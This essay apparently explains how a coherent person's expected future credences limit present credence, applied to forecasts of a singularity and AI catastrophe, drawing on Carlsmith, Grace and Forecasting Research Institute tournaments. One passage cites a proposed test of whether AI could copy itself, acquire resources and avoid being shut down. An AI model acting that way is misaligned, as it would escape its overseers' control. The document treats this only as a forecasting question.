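The rule behind this is that a coherent person's credence today equals the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the credence is c, and there is a probability p that it will rise to x times c. Even if it falls to zero otherwise, the average is p × x × c. This can't be more than c, so

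p ≤ 1/x

A coherent person therefore gives at most a 1 in 2 chance to their credence ever doubling, and at most 1 in 10 to its ever rising tenfold. For someone who gives a singularity by 2050 a 2% chance, the limits are:

| Later credence | Greatest chance they can give to ever reaching it |
|---|---|
| 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% |

Now suppose this person admits that the next generation of models has an even chance of shaking them enough to raise their estimate to 10%. That possibility alone contributes 0.5 × 10% = 5% to the average, so their credence today should be at least 5%, rather than the 2% that matches how the future feels before they have seen the models.

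They could also keep the 2% and decide that the shaken reaction would be a mistake. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem far more likely once the plane is in the air, and rightly ignores this when booking. Carlsmith, however, usually trusts his later self about AI, because his later self will have seen more. He thinks he should also trust that later view if he meets a very advanced system and finds it less alarming than he expected.

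He caught himself making the same mistake. In a 2021 report he estimated a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill or permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and a 65% chance that AI capable of causing one would exist by then. Together these figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed. When he imagined facing such AI, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

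The limit also applies to people who are waiting for a respectable authority. Suppose someone puts the chance of a singularity by 2050 below one in a thousand, but says that a paper in a leading journal would raise their estimate above 1%. If they think such a paper has even a 10% chance of appearing, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. The same limit applies to enthusiasts. Someone who is 95% sure of a singularity by 2050 sees a 5% chance that there won't be one, so they can give at most a 10% chance to their confidence ever falling to 50%.

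Very small credences need caution, because people often make them up on the spot. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40, and their questioner accuses them of an impossibly large change of mind. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that, in the institute's research, members of the public gave a risk of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. Someone who finds that an old figure was far too low should therefore correct it at once, even if that breaks the rule.

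### Why some changes of mind are predictable

Under this rule, people can sometimes predict which way they will change their mind, though the rule is sometimes taken to forbid it. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to check the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise. The rule still holds because a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point exactly balances a 1% chance of losing ninety-nine.

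Carlsmith takes a less obvious example from Grace. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign after a mile that says so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is therefore 8%. You also expect, with 80% probability, to pass no sign, and then the chance will be 10%. You can predict that you will become more worried, although you will probably survive. The average is unchanged:

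0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%

A sceptic about the singularity can be in the same position. Suppose they think human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, that if it does there is a 4% chance of a singularity by 2050, and that if it doesn't there is no chance of one by then. They now give a singularity by 2050 a 2% chance, and they should think it equally likely that in 2040 they will give it 4% or zero. If they instead jump to 20% when human-level AI arrives, either they had the 4% wrong or they have learned something surprising about what such systems do.

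The rise also has to be followed by a fall. In Grace's other example, a long car journey that might be cancelled, the chance of an accident today rises as departure approaches, then falls as fewer miles remain. If human-level AI arrives in 2040 and the world still looks ordinary in 2048, credence in a singularity by 2050 should already be falling fast.

These examples work only because the traveller has no evidence in advance about whether the waterfall is big. Evidence about a singularity does arrive early, for example as measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, so Carlsmith expects it to move people, on the whole, towards the truth. A sceptic who is right should expect to grow more sceptical over the years, and one who expects to grow more worried should ask whether their credence is too low.

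### Four months of argument

If people disbelieved only because they had not thought hard enough about the arguments, a long discussion should have weakened their disbelief. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts to one another, and could earn money by persuading others.

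The questions were mainly about disaster, but some were about dates. According to Hadshar, who analysed those answers with the institute, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The median expert gave 45.5%, though at most fifteen experts answered. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 was about 75%. But they thought an economic transformation was much less likely, giving only a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The experts gave 19%.

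Neither side changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by Bayes's rule. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, when nobody would prove them wrong for decades.

Participants had simpler complaints. In comments on the institute's announcement, one wrote that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that his teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

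### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were specialists worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants held about 35 moderated video calls and, with the organisers, proposed about 250 tests of who was right.

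| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

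The discussion contributed little to the small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to the danger after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two sides, because each could summarise the other's arguments much as the other would have put them.

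The last row of the table is the closest to a forecast of a singularity. The two groups agreed almost exactly on whether very capable AI would exist this century, but differed by 405 years on when it would replace people as the main influence on events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. People with such different starting points can understand the same argument equally well and give it very different weights.

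The best test they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes, but gave that only a 1% chance. This is consistent with Carlsmith's limit, under which a tenfold rise can have at most a 10% chance.

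### What it means that argument failed

One reader of the results thought the worried side should take its failure to persuade the sceptics as a strong warning. If a long argument can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably too weak to overcome the general rule that long arguments about the future are wrong. The sceptics' continued doubt supports disbelief better than anyone's private feeling does, because they had studied the arguments for weeks and had a record that others could check.

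But that record comes mostly from questions about the next two years, and on AI it is poor. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compared the tournament's forecasts with the first 38 results. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

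The same results also contain the best evidence for trusting gut feeling. Over all 38 questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, individual forecasters couldn't beat a rule that predicted no change. An intuition that tomorrow will resemble today is therefore a good guide to most subjects, though it would have been wrong about the AI benchmarks, where scores rose faster than either group expected. Accuracy on these questions also didn't show whom to trust about the long run, since accurate forecasters were as worried about 2100 as inaccurate ones.

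Rational people can also disagree because they started with different priors. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that two rational people can't disagree if they start with the same prior, each knows the other's final credence, and each knows that the other knows theirs. The sceptics and the worried group plainly had different priors, so the theorem doesn't show that either was irrational.

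Small changes in belief are common in such projects anyway. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that someone had changed their beliefs. About 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Argument can shift firm beliefs in other settings. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a chatbot lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by using evidence to answer the reasons they gave. But conspiracy theories usually concern past events, so there are facts to look up, while a sceptic who thinks the world changes slowly can't look up what it will be like in 2050.

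### Acting on a credence without feeling it

Someone who decides that their disbelief is weak evidence might try to get rid of it by picturing the future until it feels real, but this can be harmful. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, the student who became depressed when his feelings caught up with his beliefs reports that he also grew less interested in helping others and more interested in saving himself. He thinks that feeling his beliefs has, on balance, made him worse at forming true ones. He advises people who can already act on beliefs they don't feel to leave their feelings alone, at least if they are as vulnerable as he was.

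He feared dying, so someone who looks forward to a singularity might not suffer in the same way. They might instead neglect their savings or their health because they expect technology to take care of both. Carlsmith wants his intuitions to be more accurate, but he agrees that staying motivated and well is a separate skill, and he doesn't think making a disaster vivid always helps.

Many decisions don't need the feeling. People buy fire insurance without ever feeling that their house will burn down. Suppose someone is choosing between a long training for a secure profession and a shorter one that leaves them freer to adapt. They value the long training at 100 if 2050 is ordinary and at nothing if a singularity has come by then. They value the short one at 70 and 40. If p is their credence in a singularity by 2050, the two are equally good when

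100 × (1 − p) = 70 × (1 − p) + 40 × p

which gives p ≈ 43%. Above that, they should choose the short training. At 50% it is worth 55 to them and the long one 50. If they lower their credence to 47% because of their disbelief, the short training still wins, by 56 to 53.

The choice is harder for someone whose credence keeps crossing 43%. Carlsmith says his estimates of the danger from AI vary from day to day, and Grace suggests that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If she is right, that person should write down an estimate on several days, with the reasons that seemed important each time, and decide only after reading all the reasons together.
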